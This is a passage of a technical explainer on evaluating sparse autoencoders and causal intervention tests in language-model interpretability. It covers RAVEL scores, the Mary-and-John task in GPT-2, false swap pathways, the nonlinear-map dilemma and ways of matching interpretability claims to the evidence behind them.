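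Vafaii and colleagues also scored the published Gemma Scope SAEs, where width alone had little effect on the RAVEL score. Among those with 65 to 82 active latents, the score stayed between 0.69 and 0.71 at every width from 16,000 to a million. The number of active latents had a much larger effect. At a width of 16,000, the score rose from 0.60 with 22 active latents to 0.75 with 445. In these SAEs, the better fit that usually comes with extra width apparently did not improve control over the attributes RAVEL tests.

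### A task whose variables are known

RAVEL's attributes are human categories, and the network may not compute with them. In *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2025) avoided some of this uncertainty by using the Mary-and-John task mentioned earlier, because researchers had already traced how GPT-2 Small performs it. In this task, the network has to name the person who appears only once in the sentence.

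According to the earlier work, some attention heads detect which name occurs twice and where it is. Other heads then avoid that name and copy the remaining one to the output. This suggests three variables: the name to predict, the repeated name, and the order in which the two names first appear.

With the variables known, the researchers could build a dictionary directly from labelled sentences. The direction for "the answer is Mary" is

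$$u_{\text{Mary}} = \mathbb{E}[a \mid \text{the answer is Mary}] - \mathbb{E}[a] ,$$

the average activation $a$ on sentences with that answer, minus the average over all sentences. To change the answer from Mary to Alex, a researcher subtracts $u_{\text{Mary}}$ and adds $u_{\text{Alex}}$. The edit succeeds if the network then predicts the same word as it does with the activation from a sentence that really has Alex in Mary's place.

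The equivalent edit with an SAE removes one latent active on the original sentence and adds one active on the rewritten sentence. Makelov and colleagues chose these latents in two ways. In the first, they picked the pair that brought the activation closest to its value on the rewritten sentence, regardless of what the latents meant. In the second, they picked the latents that best predicted the names in question.

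They also measured how much of the original reconstruction each edit removed. An SAE could have a separate latent for every combination of the two names and their order, about 100,000 latents in this task. Swapping one of these for another would change the answer correctly, but only by overwriting the whole reconstruction, as the animal latents did. A precise edit should remove about as much as the supervised edit does.

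The ordinary ReLU SAEs were clearly worse than the supervised dictionary by these measures. Gated SAEs, an older variant, were competitive with it, and so were TopK SAEs, especially when the researchers chose latents by closeness. Editing more than two latents in the ReLU SAEs helped only slightly.

The TopK SAEs succeeded under favourable conditions. The researchers trained them on sentences from this one task and gave them three active latents to match the number of variables. ReLU SAEs trained on general web text were even worse at editing than those trained on the task. Another test used TopK SAEs trained on the general data of a small model of children's stories. Editing as many as eight of their latents did not reproduce the full effect of the supervised directions. Researchers normally train SAEs on general text, so these weaker results are more relevant to ordinary use.

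Knowing the variables also revealed an omission that reconstruction error would probably have hidden. In one attention head, the name to predict and the repeated name affected the output by about the same amount. Yet with 8,192 latents and a suitable sparsity penalty, the SAE had a reasonably accurate latent for 85% of the names to predict and only 10% of the repeated names. With 1,024 latents, the figure for repeated names was 5%.

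The likely cause was that the directions for the names to predict were slightly longer, so fitting them reduced the error more. When Makelov and colleagues subtracted part of these directions from the activations and retrained, the SAEs found more of the repeated names. A variable the network uses can therefore be missing from a dictionary because another variable accounts for more of the variance.

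The SAEs had the opposite problem with the order of the names, which has only two possible values. They often split it among ten or more latents, each active on a small group of sentences with no clear meaning in common. Makelov's team checked whether this was overfitting by training with other seeds and datasets. The resulting latents were more alike than chance would explain, so random details of one run or sample can't be the whole cause of the splitting.

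A toy model points to the training objective instead. The researchers drew data from two round clouds of Gaussian noise, so an ideal SAE would need one latent for each cloud. An SAE with enough randomly placed latents achieved a lower loss than this ideal one, even with unlimited data, because the extra latents helped to fit the noise within each cloud.

The supervised dictionary is limited by the variables the researcher supplies, and Makelov and colleagues found that this choice greatly affected the results. They also tried a more expressive set of variables. The resulting dictionary learned to approximate the directions they already had, which is some support for the original three variables.

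### How causal tests can overfit

Before researchers can swap a variable, they have to find the part of the activation that carries it. If they search for that part by trying swaps and keeping what works, the search can overfit just as an SAE can.

One common search method is to train a mask that assigns each neuron or latent a number between 0 and 1. This number sets how much of its value comes from the source input, with the rest coming from the base. Training adjusts the numbers until the swaps produce the desired answers, with a penalty that keeps the selected set small. A dictionary of 16,384 latents has $2^{16{,}384}$ possible sets, so with few training pairs, some sets will work only on those pairs. The version of RAVEL in *SAEBench* trains such a mask, so its scores depend on the search as well as the SAE.

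Huang and colleagues guard against this by splitting either the entities or the prompt templates, using half to find the variable and a quarter for the final test. The split mattered in the early layers of Llama2-7B, where the directions found by the best method failed on new entities. A smaller bias remains in the published scores because the researchers tested each method at 32 layers and reported the layer with the highest test score. They could have used the remaining quarter of the data to choose the layer.

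Held-out inputs can't reveal every false success. In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) showed that a swap can produce the predicted output through a pathway that the network doesn't normally use. Three neurons are enough for an example:

- Neuron 1 carries a variable $v$, and later layers use it.
- Neuron 2 also carries $v$, but later layers ignore it.
- Neuron 3 is zero on every real input, although later layers would respond if it were not.

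Let the output be neuron 1 plus twice neuron 3. An input with $v = 0$ gives the activation (0, 0, 0) and the output 0, and an input with $v = 1$ gives (1, 1, 0) and the output 1. If a researcher replaces only the first input's component along (0, 0.71, 0.71) with the second input's, the activation becomes (0, 0.5, 0.5) and the output becomes 1, as if $v$ had changed to 1.

The swap reads $v$ from neuron 2, which has no effect on the output, and writes it into neuron 3, which normally carries nothing. It bypasses neuron 1, through which $v$ actually affects the output. Testing on new inputs would not reveal this, because the swap works for any two values of $v$.

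In this example, a researcher can find the mistake by splitting the direction into the part that affects later layers and the part that doesn't. Swapping neuron 2 alone doesn't change the output. Swapping neuron 3 alone doesn't either, because it is zero on both inputs. Swapping neuron 1 alone changes the output from 0 to 1. The false result also requires neuron 3 to have a value of 0.5, which no real input produces.

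An SAE is unlikely to learn the misleading direction, because including a neuron that never varies would worsen its reconstruction. A search trained on the results of swaps is likely to find it, because swapping along that direction produces the intended effect. Makelov and colleagues argue that a researcher needs further evidence before treating the chosen part of an activation as the place where the network keeps the variable, but they don't conclude that such swaps are useless.

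The most serious problem arises when the alignment map can take any form. So far each variable has corresponded to a set of latents or a few directions, but the definition of causal abstraction also allows maps that transform the activation in a complicated, nonlinear way. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under reasonable assumptions, for any neural network and any algorithm, some such map aligns the two.

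For intuition, suppose a hundred inputs all have different activations. An unrestricted map can act as a lookup table, assigning each activation whatever values the chosen algorithm's variables should have for that input. After a swap, the map can convert the new combination of values into an activation that leads to the output the algorithm predicts. As long as the network can produce every output needed, the swaps will succeed, even if the network does nothing like the algorithm.

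Requiring a linear map avoids this, but it assumes that networks represent features linearly. Sutter and colleagues argue that causal abstraction is uninformative without some assumption of this kind, and that there is no principled way to decide how much complexity to accept in exchange for accuracy. Linear maps are a sensible starting point because the next layer, apart from normalisation, starts by multiplying the activation by a matrix, so it can easily use information in a linear form. However, a network could still store some variables in a more complicated form.

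Randomised controls can help here, as they did with probes. A researcher can fit the same kind of map to an untrained network with the same architecture. If swaps succeed almost as often as they do in the trained network, the map itself probably accounts for most of the success. The researcher can also keep the trained network but fit the map to a deliberately wrong algorithm, such as finding the nearest animal when there is good evidence that the network uses separate measurements. The map should then do badly on new pairs.

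These controls need the same training budget as the main test, and researchers should report the difference in performance between the two for maps of several levels of complexity. A linear map that works much better in the trained network than in the controls is more convincing evidence than a deep map that works almost perfectly in both.

### Matching the claim to the evidence

*Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) uses three levels from the theory of causation to sort interpretability claims by the kind of evidence they need.

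Association is the weakest evidence that a model uses a variable. If a latent is active whenever a model refuses a request, a researcher can say that refusal is readable from that layer. An SAE's reconstruction error and the accuracy of its latent descriptions are also associational evidence. Interventions support the further claim that changing the latent changes how often the model refuses, under the conditions tested. They don't show that the latent is *the* mechanism of refusal, or that the effect will carry over to new attempts to bypass refusal.

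The highest level is counterfactual claims about a particular case, such as whether a given change would have made the model refuse a harmful request that it answered. Joshi and colleagues consider such claims largely unverifiable without controlled supervision. That seems too pessimistic for individual prompts, because the network is normally deterministic and a researcher can repeat the prompt with the change and observe the result. It is harder to know what would happen with prompts and changes that nobody has tried.

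In a pilot study, Joshi and colleagues examined 186 claims in 50 interpretability papers and found that readers could interpret about half as claiming more than the evidence supported. They add that verbs like "encodes" may just be a convention in the field, so the figure measures the risk of misunderstanding more than the rate of error.

A successful swap also shows only that changing one part of the activation is enough to change the output. Other parts may carry the same variable. To find out whether the network needs this part, a researcher has to remove it and check whether the network still produces the right output. Even then, removing a part the network normally relies on may have little effect, because other components can take over. In the task with Mary and John, GPT-2 has attention heads that can do this when others stop working, so Makelov and colleagues edited whole groups of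 heads together.

Swaps can only distinguish quantities that vary separately in the inputs. If every long-necked animal in the test requests also had long legs, a latent for overall height could pass every swap meant to test neck length. Joshi and colleagues make the same point about sentiment and topic in text. The researcher would need requests for animals with long necks and short legs, or would have to set the two values directly and look at the picture.
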